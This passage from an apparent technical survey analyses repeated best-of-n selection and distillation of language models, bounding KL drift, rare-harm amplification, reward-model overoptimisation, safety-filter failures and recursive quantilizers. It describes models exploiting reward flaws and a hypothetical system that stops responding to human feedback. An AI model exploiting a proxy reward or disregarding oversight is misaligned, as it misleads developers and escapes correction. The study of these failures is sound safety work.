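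For best-of-2 with a = 0.6, the bound is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, while the true limit is 0.087 nats. The bound is loose because the proof first bounds the maximum probability ratio and then takes its logarithm. The bound on the ratio is more useful than the theorem to a developer worried about harm, because it also bounds cost, which the KL figure alone does not. The proof uses only the fact that selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it also covers plain best-of-n.

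A second theorem shows that the model still improves. For any λ, the average of exp(r) after every round exceeds its value under the reference model by at least

[λ/(1+λ)³] · [(n−1)/n] · V/exp(r*)

where V is the variance of exp(r) under the reference model and r* is the highest reward. For the two-answer coin with rewards of 1 and 0, n = 2 and a = 0.6, this guarantees a gain of 0.020 on a starting value of 1.86. The actual gain in the limit is 0.129.

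Their third stability result concerns training on a mixture of real data and unselected model outputs. Let d bound the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the best fit the network can achieve (the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other). Let α be the minimum curvature of the average log-likelihood at that best fit, and let L limit how quickly the curvature changes from one data point to another. If Ld < α and λ < α/(2Ld), a model that starts close enough to the best fit converges to it exponentially fast. The KL divergence of the best fit from the model shrinks, up to minor factors, as

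{λ(α + Ld) / [α + λ(α − Ld)]}^(2t)

When the network can match the data perfectly, d is zero and this becomes (1−a)^(2t), so any positive share of real data is enough. This result no longer holds with selection, because the loop then changes the distribution that best fits the data.

That theorem measures KL divergence from the reference to the model, averaging over the reference's answers. In this direction, mixing gives a bound for every positive a. Each answer keeps at least a share a of its base probability, so

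KL(π₀ ‖ π_t) ≤ ln(1/a)

With a = 0.25, the divergence never exceeds 1.39 nats, even when a harmful answer that began at one in a million grows to two thirds of all answers. The divergence is an average over the base model's answers, which almost never include the harmful one, so the harm's growth hardly affects it. The bound does show that mixing preserves variety, but mixing also prevents selection from removing a harm entirely, because at least a fraction a of its original rate always remains.

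KL divergence in the usual direction doesn't bound cost either. At the threshold, with a = 0.5 and best-of-2, KL(π_t ‖ π₀) levels off at no more than 0.307 nats, but the probability of a top-ranked harm with base probability ε settles at √ε. A one-in-a-million harm therefore becomes a thousand times as common.

Zhao and colleagues proved that above the same threshold the loop has exactly one limit, whatever model it starts from. Each round multiplies the total variation distance to that limit by at most n(1−a). In the running example this factor is 0.8, so at most 11% of the initial distance remains after ten rounds. Small errors in the rewards then change the models only in proportion to the size of the errors, which is not true without mixing.

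Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges below the threshold when there are finitely many candidates. With plain best-of-n and a fixed ranking, it converges for every a, because the probability of an answer at or below any given quantile never rises from one round to the next and cannot drop below zero. Convergence is only weakly reassuring, though, since the limit may be a model that gives the top answer two thirds of the time.

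Choosing among candidates probabilistically, instead of always taking the best, can lower the threshold for the base share. When rewards span a range of 1, choosing this way among four candidates makes no answer more than 1.90 times as likely per round, so a base share above 47% is enough, compared with 75% for plain best-of-4.

Mixing gives weaker protection against malicious users. If a fraction φ of users is malicious, Wei and Zhang prove that the long-run average of exp(r) for honest users is at least its value under the real data plus (φ/a)·C, where C is the lowest covariance, over all rounds, between the exponentiated rewards of honest and malicious users. When C is negative, the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement, and Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. The limit on the maximum ratio still holds because it doesn't depend on who makes the selection.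 With best-of-2 and a = 0.6, no answer can become more than three times as common as in the base distribution, though malicious users can still make the model less useful.

The experiments of Ferbach and colleagues fit the theory but do not test the threshold. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and selected images by how confidently a classifier recognised them. When the generator was retrained only on selected images, the class proportions grew steadily more unequal. When two thirds of the data were real (λ = 1/2), the proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Simulations on two-dimensional data were also stable at λ = 1, which the KL theorem does not cover for any n of 2 or more, so the condition is sufficient for stability in this sense but not necessary.

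### Multiplying distributions instead of mixing them

Yang and colleagues anchor repeated best-of-n in a different way in *Faster WIND*. They multiply powers of three distributions and rescale the result:

π_{t+1} ∝ S_t^(α₁) · π_t^(α₂) · π₀^(1−α₁−α₂)

α₁ = η / [(1+βη)(n−1)]

α₂ = (n−1−η) / [(1+βη)(n−1)]

The step size η controls how far each round moves, and β sets the strength of the pull towards the base model π₀. The exponent on π₀ is βη/(1+βη). For example, with n = 2, η = 1 and β = 2, the selected distribution has exponent 1/3, π₀ has exponent 2/3, and the current model has exponent 0.

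Yang and colleagues prove that this loop converges to a Nash equilibrium of the log-win-rate game described earlier, except that each player's objective now also subtracts β times the KL divergence of their model from π₀. The proof compares every answer's probability with that of a top-scoring answer. For a lower-scoring answer, the ratio of its probability to the top-scoring answer's falls in every round and cannot go below zero, so it must approach a limit.

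This argument requires a finite set of answers, each with positive probability under π₀, but the proof uses the selection formula for models that never repeat an answer, and that formula is only approximate for a finite set. On the two-answer coin with n = 2, η = 1 and β = 2, the proof's formula leads to a model that gives the better answer 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for exact best-of-2.

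The continuous case shows how strong the pull has to be. Suppose π_t matches best-of-N_t from the base model. Its density over base-model quantiles is then proportional to u^(N_t−1), and selecting from it gives a density proportional to u^(nN_t−1). The base model's density is flat. Combining the exponents gives

N_{t+1} − 1 = α₁(nN_t − 1) + α₂(N_t − 1)

and substituting for α₁ and α₂ gives

N_{t+1} = [(1+η)N_t + βη] / (1+βη)

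The number of candidates n has dropped out, because α₁ compensates for it. If β is above 1, the effective n settles at

N = β/(β−1)

The maximum ratio approaches the same value, so this is also a cost bound. If β is below 1, the effective n grows without limit, and once it is large each round multiplies it by (1+η)/(1+βη). At β = 1 exactly, each round adds η/(1+η). With η = 1, the figures are:

| β | Effective n after 10 rounds | Effective n after 100 rounds | Limit |
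|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 6 | 51 | none |
| 0.5 | 34.5 | 6 × 10¹² | none |
| 0 (no anchoring) | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | none |

At low β, a penalty towards a fixed model can fail to stop the drift because the opponent in the game keeps improving. The best reply to an opponent that matches best-of-N has a density proportional to u^(N/β), which is best-of-(1 + N/β). Since 1 + N/β is always larger than N when β is below 1, each player keeps outdoing the other. If the opponent were always π₀, the best reply would be best-of-(1 + 1/β), or best-of-3 for β = 0.5.

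The convergence theorem guarantees a limit for every positive β. This is consistent with the table, despite appearances, because with finitely many answers the growth ends once the model gives only the top answer. For base models whose answers are all equally likely, the proof's formula implies this collapse whenever β is 1 or less. Suppose some lower-ranked answers survived, and let p be the final probability of the lowest of them and c that of the top answer. Nothing ranks below the lowest survivor, so its quantile under the final model is also p, and equilibrium requires p/c = p^(1/β). But p^(1/β) is at most p, so c would have to be at least 1, which is impossible if other answers survive. For a real language model, the effective n can keep growing until it is comparable to one over the top answer's probability under the base model.

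Replacing the log of the win rate with the win rate itself removes this problem. Yang and colleagues base their WIND method on that version of the game. In its exact form, each round raises the current model to the power 1/(1+βη) and π₀ to the power βη/(1+βη), then multiplies by exp[ηw/(1+βη)], where w is an answer's win rate against the current model. The influence of each past round shrinks by a factor of 1+βη in every later one. Since w is at most 1, the accumulated exponent never exceeds 1/β, and for a loop that starts at π₀ the maximum ratio never exceeds

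exp(1/β)

The limit is exp(R/β) for any sequence of rewards that span a range of at most R. For R = 1, this is 7.4 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Yang and colleagues treat the two games as approximately interchangeable when β is small, but their guarantee is very weak for large answer sets. With 10,000 equally likely answers and one best answer, it limits the total absolute difference between the two equilibria to 0.1 only if β is below about two millionths. In their simulation with 100 equally likely answers per prompt, the two solutions grew closer at much larger values, as β fell from 0.1 to 0.01. By then, both models almost always give the top answer, so this agreement does not extend to a penalty strong enough to keep a model near π₀.

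### Anchors that follow the student

J-BOND has no permanent tie to π₀, because its anchor is a moving average of the student. On Gemma 7B, this anchor gave the same reward with less drift than one replaced every 50 steps. The averaging rate was 0.02, so each new anchor was 98% the old anchor and 2% the student. Sessa and colleagues report that averaging reduces variance and makes training more stable, so drift probably fell because averaging removed random movement that didn't increase the reward.

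An averaged anchor follows the student indefinitely. If the student's weights move at a steady speed, an anchor with an averaging rate of 0.02 settles 49 steps behind and then moves at the same speed. A smaller rate lengthens the lag, but only a rate of zero fixes the anchor in place.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the pull of a KL penalty is roughly proportional to the distance from the anchor, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. A fixed anchor therefore pulls harder as the student moves away, while the pull of an averaged anchor depends only on its lag and soon stops growing. After 500 steps of steady movement, the student's divergence from a 49-step-old anchor would be about a hundredth of its divergence from π₀. A developer who monitored only the penalty would see it stay small and stable while the student kept moving away from π₀.

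The optional penalty in J-BOND, with strength γ, has the same weakness. Consider a student that minimises its backward KL from the anchor's best-of-2 distribution plus γ times its KL divergence from the anchor. The exact solution is

π ∝ S^(1/(1+γ)) · anchor^(γ/(1+γ))

where S is the best-of-2 distribution. In the continuous case, this is best-of-m from the anchor, with

m = 1 + 1/(1+γ)

A penalty of γ = 2 thus turns best-of-2 into best-of-1.33. If the student then becomes the next anchor, the effective n still grows by a third every round. It reaches 17.8 after ten rounds, compared with 1,024 without the penalty, and passes 1,000 after 25. Anchoring only the penalty to π₀ and still drawing candidates from the latest model gives the *Faster WIND* update with β = γ and η = 1, and the effective n then never exceeds 2. J-BOND's full loss also includes a forward KL term and its anchor moves continuously,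 so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions for a particular run.

When Sessa and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, a stronger penalty slowed the drift and could also improve the reward obtained for a given KL divergence. That is a good reason to use the penalty, but a longer run could still drift as far as a shorter run with a weaker penalty.

Developers have reasons to update the reference during training. Zhu and colleagues note that, in training image generators, a fixed reference becomes a poor match for the current model, which makes the estimated probability ratios noisy. They therefore use a slowly averaged reference for the probability ratios and the original, pretrained generator as the reference for a KL penalty. They sample the original with classifier-free guidance, which makes images follow the prompt more closely, because without it the penalty would pull the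 model towards poor images. They also scale the penalty by the reward, so that it is weak for low-scoring images, where the model has most to learn, and strong for high-scoring ones, where the model might be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for legible text, a reference that followed the model being trained too closely sped up training but made the divergence from the original model large and unstable. The images degenerated into plain words on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but left out the rest of the prompt.

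The complete method raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and left ImageReward, a score meant to reflect human preference, at its original 0.87 on other prompts. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, reached an accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the fixed penalty may explain only part of the gap. Varying the strength of the fixed penalty within the new method gives more direct evidence. A weaker penalty let the reward rise faster, but a stronger one generally produced better-looking images.

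## How many rounds to run

A developer may need to stop because average quality starts to fall, as a result of flaws in the proxy reward, or because the bound on expected harm rises above what the developer can accept. With a fixed ranking and exact distillation, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single best-of-N selection with N = n^k, so average quality and the bound both depend only on N. A developer can therefore measure best-of-n at large n to see what to expect after many rounds.

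### When average quality starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the winners with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over the base model followed

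R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with data up to n = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is a KL divergence of K* = α²/(4β²), and returns to zero at four times that divergence. After k rounds the divergence is k ln n − 1 + n^(−k), so the turning point comes at about

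k* = (1 + K*)/ln n

Suppose the peak is at 4 nats. Best-of-2 then reaches it after about seven rounds:

| Rounds of best-of-2 | KL from π₀ (nats) | Gain as a share of the peak | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 39% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 64% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 90% | 16 |
| 7 | 3.86 | 100% | 128 |
| 10 | 5.93 | 95% | 1,024 |
| 15 | 9.40 | 72% | 32,768 |
| 20 | 12.86 | 37% | 1 million |
| 25 | 16.33 | −4% | 34 million |

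Quality changes little near the peak, but the cost bound doubles every round. Stopping after four rounds instead of seven loses a tenth of the gain and divides the bound by eight. A developer who added up the KL divergence of each round would expect to reach 4 nats only after about 21 rounds, and by then more than two thirds of the gain would be lost.

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from the single-round formula rather than measuring it, so their curve is a function of n. The developer should therefore put n^k into the same formula, even for prompts where the formula overstates the true divergence. A limit taken from a reinforcement learning run would be misleading, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. Its gains also followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward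 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with quality judged by GPT-4.

A developer can estimate the turning point before training anything. The developer can sample 1,024 answers from the base model for each of a few hundred prompts, simulate best-of-2, best-of-4 and so on up to best-of-1,024, and ask people to rate the selected answers. These ratings predict average quality after each of the first ten rounds of best-of-2, apart from any errors that distillation adds.

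Retraining the reward model between rounds may postpone the turning point. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect for their reinforcement learning curve, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up. If k rounds with fresh reward models each cover a distance d/k, the final gain is higher by βd ln k. The same assumptions applied to the best-of-n curve give

R = d(α − βd/k)

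which puts the peak k times as far away. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of result to fail beyond some number of rounds, and Wolf and colleagues later found little improvement after three cycles. The assumptions also pull against each other. Distances add when successive reward models agree, as in the Gaussian example earlier, but a fresh start requires the new model not to share the old one's errors.

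### How far the preference data can support selection

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data delayed over-optimisation, but they had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

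gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data cannot identify anything better than the best of those, and the best of m Gaussian draws is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average.

Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM). Setting this equal to the divergence after k rounds gives

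k ln n ≈ 1 + ln(pM)

so each doubling of the preference data justifies one more round of best-of-2. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify about nine more.

To test the formula, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. These fits concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so only the theory supports the rule of one round per doubling. The developer would also have to estimate p.

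In this theory, an ideal proxy scores each answer by its average true reward given the preference data. The expected score of the selected answers then equals their expected true reward, and selecting harder never lowers it. If quality falls, the reward model differs from this ideal, usually by giving high scores to answers unlike those in its training data.

### Light and heavy tails

The distribution of the proxy's errors determines whether there is a turning point. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a proxy equal to true quality plus an independent error. One of their models keeps only answers that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does, and repeating the quantilizer raises the threshold.

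If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, average quality returns to the base model's level as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from a large error, so the answer is on average no better than a random one. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

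Gaussian errors are an example of the favourable case. If the error has the same variance as true quality, half of the proxy's gain is a gain in true quality. True quality then rises by about 1.5 of its standard deviations after five rounds of best-of-2, 2.3 after ten and 3.4 after twenty.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n up to N = 512, or nine rounds of best-of-2, with several error distributions and with true quality limited to a fixed range:

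| Error distribution | Average quality up to N = 512 | Prediction for larger N |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Kept rising | Keeps rising |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levelled off | Stays level |
| Student's t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Rose, then fell | Returns to the base level |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | Kept rising | Eventually falls |

The last row shows the risk of stopping only when a decline is visible. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. With ν degrees of freedom, the remaining gain eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), so it halves every ν rounds of best-of-2. With 30 degrees of freedom, the decline is too slow to appear within nine rounds.

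Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model with one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. A sample of that size is large enough to show the scores that about fourteen rounds of best-of-2 would reach. When they searched directly for high-scoring text, the best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and the chat model would produce it with probability about e^(−1,340). It would take about 1,900 rounds of best-of-2 to make such a text common.

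Light tails do not rule out over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues had already observed in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it happens because error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy errs only on answers within one standard deviation of average. Those errors vary more than quality does, so the highest scores all go to mediocre answers. However hard the developer selects, average quality cannot rise more than one standard deviation above the base model's.

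*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case, in which answers are either correct or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones vary more, best-of-n at first improves accuracy and later reduces it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

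n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Solving n^k = n* for k gives the number of rounds. When the means differ by 1, the crossover comes after about eight rounds of best-of-2 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and after two if they differ by 0.6. The formula is only approximate and does not depend on how common wrong answers are, so it is better suited to comparing reward models than to deciding when to stop.

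The turning point also varies between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the upper tail of the proxy scores with a separate parameter for each prompt, and uses it to analyse when to rely on high scores in selection and when to be cautious about them. A developer who runs the same number of rounds on every prompt will probably stop too early on some and too late on others. The developer could leave a prompt out of later rounds, but this works only if training on the remaining prompts does not change the model's answers to it.

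### Cautious rewards and imperfect filters

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how far accuracy can fall. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to pick one. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the Llama model's ordinary answers, and based the penalty on the network's prediction error, which they treated as a sign that an answer was unusual.

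| Test | Reward model alone: peak accuracy | At N = 512 | With penalty: peak accuracy | At N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty network trained only on GSM8K answers, but the penalty also reduced the losses on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. Adding the reward model's scores to the penalty lowered accuracy on these less familiar tasks. At N = 512, the penalty alone reached 11.9% on MATH-500 and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard.

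A penalised score is still a fixed ranking, so k rounds match one selection of size n^k. This holds only if the developer trains the penalty network once, on answers from π₀. Retraining it on each student's answers would make those answers count as ordinary, so the penalty would stop opposing drift from the base model.

Choosing among candidates probabilistically, as soft best-of-n does, can also help. In an experiment by Aminian and colleagues on a language model with 1 billion parameters, quality fell at large n when the reward model was weak, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. The soft preferences still accumulate over repeated rounds, so softer selection allows more rounds, but only a limited number.

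Another common safeguard is a safety filter that rejects answers before the reward model ranks the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that selection can amplify the filter's mistakes. In the paper's simulation, the filter correctly rejected 60% of answers, passed 39% that were safe, and mistakenly passed 1% that were unsafe. The reward model's scores varied five times as much for the unsafe answers that passed as for the safe ones. The unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192.

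Their analysis covers a single selection from a fixed model, but it also applies to repeated distillation if each round is exact. A filter that places every rejected answer below every accepted one is part of the ranking, so if the filter and the reward model stay the same, N = 8,192 corresponds to thirteen rounds of best-of-2.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver. The share of selected answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. It fell to 6.8% when they used the same candidates and filter but a different reward model, Skywork. A developer could not have predicted the direction of the change from the filter's error rate alone.

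The filter improves the worst case. If it catches 99% of harmful answers, those that can still win are a hundred times rarer, which more than offsets the 64-fold increase in the bound from six more rounds of best-of-2. But the filter lowers the bound only once, while every round doubles it.

### Budgeting for the worst case

The turning point concerns average quality, and a rare but serious harm hardly affects an average. For such harms, the developer can set a total allowance B, the largest factor by which expected cost may grow. Since the cost bounds multiply, the rounds must satisfy

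n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k ≤ B

The allowance, B, is the highest acceptable harm rate divided by the base model's harm rate. If the base model does harm at most once in a million answers and the developer can accept once in a thousand, B is 1,000, which allows at most nine rounds of best-of-2. If the turning point comes after seven rounds, the developer should stop at seven, or earlier to leave room for harm that imperfect distillation adds.

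With B = 1,024 and rounds of equal size, k rounds can each use n = 1,024^(1/k). If n must be a whole number, the longest schedule is ten rounds of best-of-2. A developer who wants more rounds has to make them weaker than best-of-2, for example by using best-of-2 for a randomly chosen share m of the training answers and a single draw for the rest. No answer then becomes more than 1 + m times as likely, so the round counts as a factor of 1 + m.

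If the rounds shrink quickly enough, there is no limit on their number. Suppose each round uses half of what remains of the allowance, measured in logarithms. The factors are 32, 5.7, 2.4, 1.5, 1.2 and so on, and their product approaches 1,024 without ever reaching it:

| Factor per round | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Rounds allowed when B = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
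| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 | over | over | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | over | 10 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 1,024^(1/2^j) in round j | 32 | 181 | 825 | 1,017 | just under 1,024 | unlimited |
| 1 + 1/j in round j | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 1,023 |

The last row shows that the product of the factors can grow without limit even if each round's factor is smaller than the one before. With factors of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on, the product after k rounds is k + 1. If the factor in round j is 1 + 1/j² instead, the product never exceeds 3.7. In general, the product stays bounded only if the logarithms of the factors have a finite sum.

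A schedule with unlimited rounds lets the developer keep making small corrections, for instance when a new reward model arrives, without exceeding the allowance. Total improvement is still limited, because the final model is no more strongly selected than best-of-1,024. Mixing enough base-model answers into each round also caps the bound.

### Testing a student as a new base

Once the allowance runs out, the developer can continue only by showing that the current student is safe enough to serve as a new trusted base. If a model does harm at rate p, then m independent answers are all harmless with probability

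(1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

This falls to 5% when pm reaches ln 20, or about 3. The developer therefore needs about 3/p answers, all harmless, to support a harm rate below p with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million answers.

To pass reliably, a model must be much safer than the standard requires. A model with a harm rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of giving three million answers without a harmful one. For a 90% chance of passing, its harm rate would have to be about 28 times lower.

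Passing a test also does not change the limit on later selection. A harm with a rate of 3/m has a 5% chance of not appearing in a test of m answers. If the reward model ranks that harm highest, best-of-m returns it whenever any of the m draws contains it, which happens with probability 95%. A test of three million answers therefore cannot justify 21 further rounds of best-of-2, which amount to best-of-2,097,152. If the acceptable harm rate is one in a thousand, the test justifies nine further rounds.

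Each student needs a new test before it becomes the next base, partly to detect any new harm introduced by distillation. If distillation were exact, a round of best-of-2 could at most double the harm rate, so three million harmless answers from the previous model would provide as much evidence as 1.5 million from the new one. Repeated testing also gives an unsafe model more chances to pass. To keep the overall risk of a wrong pass at 5% over ten tests, the developer would need 99.5% confidence in each, which takes about 5.3 million answers per test.

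These numbers assume that the test detects every harmful answer. If it detects only half, the developer needs twice as many answers. The problem is worse if the test misses the same harms as the filter or reward model used for selection, because each round may then favour those harms. The developer should keep at least one test that is not used for selection.

Testing cannot fully renew the quantilizer's guarantee, because the guarantee covers even costs that nobody has thought of, while a test covers only the harms it was designed to detect. For all other harms, the developer still has to multiply the factors from every round since π₀.

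### Letting each model judge the next

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski considers letting the systems themselves renew trust. The scheme selects whole question-answering systems instead of single answers. People supply an initial distribution over systems that they consider safe, and a way to score the systems. Quantilizing and distilling then produces a new distribution over systems. Each later round draws two systems independently, takes a scoring rule from one and a safe distribution from the other, and uses them to quantilize and distil again, without any system evaluating itself.

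Repeated rounds are meant to produce systems that understand people's feedback better than the initial scoring rule does. But the process can drift, because a poor scoring rule tends to select poor systems, which then supply the scoring rules and distributions for later rounds, and nothing outside the loop corrects them. Demski argues that the process avoids this drift only if each round's output is better than the last. Otherwise, a partly trained system might become confident that people are mistaken and stop responding to their feedback.

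A comment under the post proposes three changes. The procedure should draw candidates that differ only slightly from the current system, since small random changes to a safe system are less likely to be catastrophic. It should accept a new system only if that system improves on all earlier ones, and stop if it cannot find one. Each new system should also have a much lower risk of catastrophe than the one before it, perhaps half the risk.

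The comment leaves open how the risk would add up, but the calculation is short. The first round's risk is at most c/q, where c is the first distribution's catastrophe rate. If the catastrophe rate of the distribution then halves each time, the total over any number of rounds is at most

(c/q)(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2c/q

For c of one in a million and q = 0.1, that is 20 in a million. However, quantilizing can make catastrophes ten times as common, so to halve the original rate, the new systems' better judgement would have to eliminate 95% of the catastrophic candidates in every round.

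Requiring each round to improve on the current system can also add risk. If the current system already scores higher than 99.9% of the candidates, the procedure has to choose from the top 0.1%, which can multiply the risk by up to 1,000. The procedure should therefore stop once improvements become rare, without waiting for them to run out.

The main weakness is that earlier systems judge whether the risk has fallen. The comment acknowledges that a single bad risk evaluation in the chain can itself be catastrophic. If each evaluation independently has a 0.1% chance of approving a catastrophic successor, the chance of at least one such approval in 100 rounds is nearly 10%. The mistakes probably would not be independent, because a bad judge helps to choose the next one.

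People could not check the claimed reductions by sampling. Each time the probability of harm halves, the number of harmless samples needed to confirm it doubles, so checking ten halvings from one in a million would take about three billion samples. In Demski's scheme, each sample would be a whole system to evaluate.

Another participant in the discussion doubts that any method will remain safe at every level of capability, and prefers to notice failures and fix them along the way. One suggested system uses a safe baseline policy except in situations on an approved list, which people can extend over time. In repeated distillation, the base model π₀ could be that baseline, and the student would answer only the kinds of prompt on which it had passed a test.
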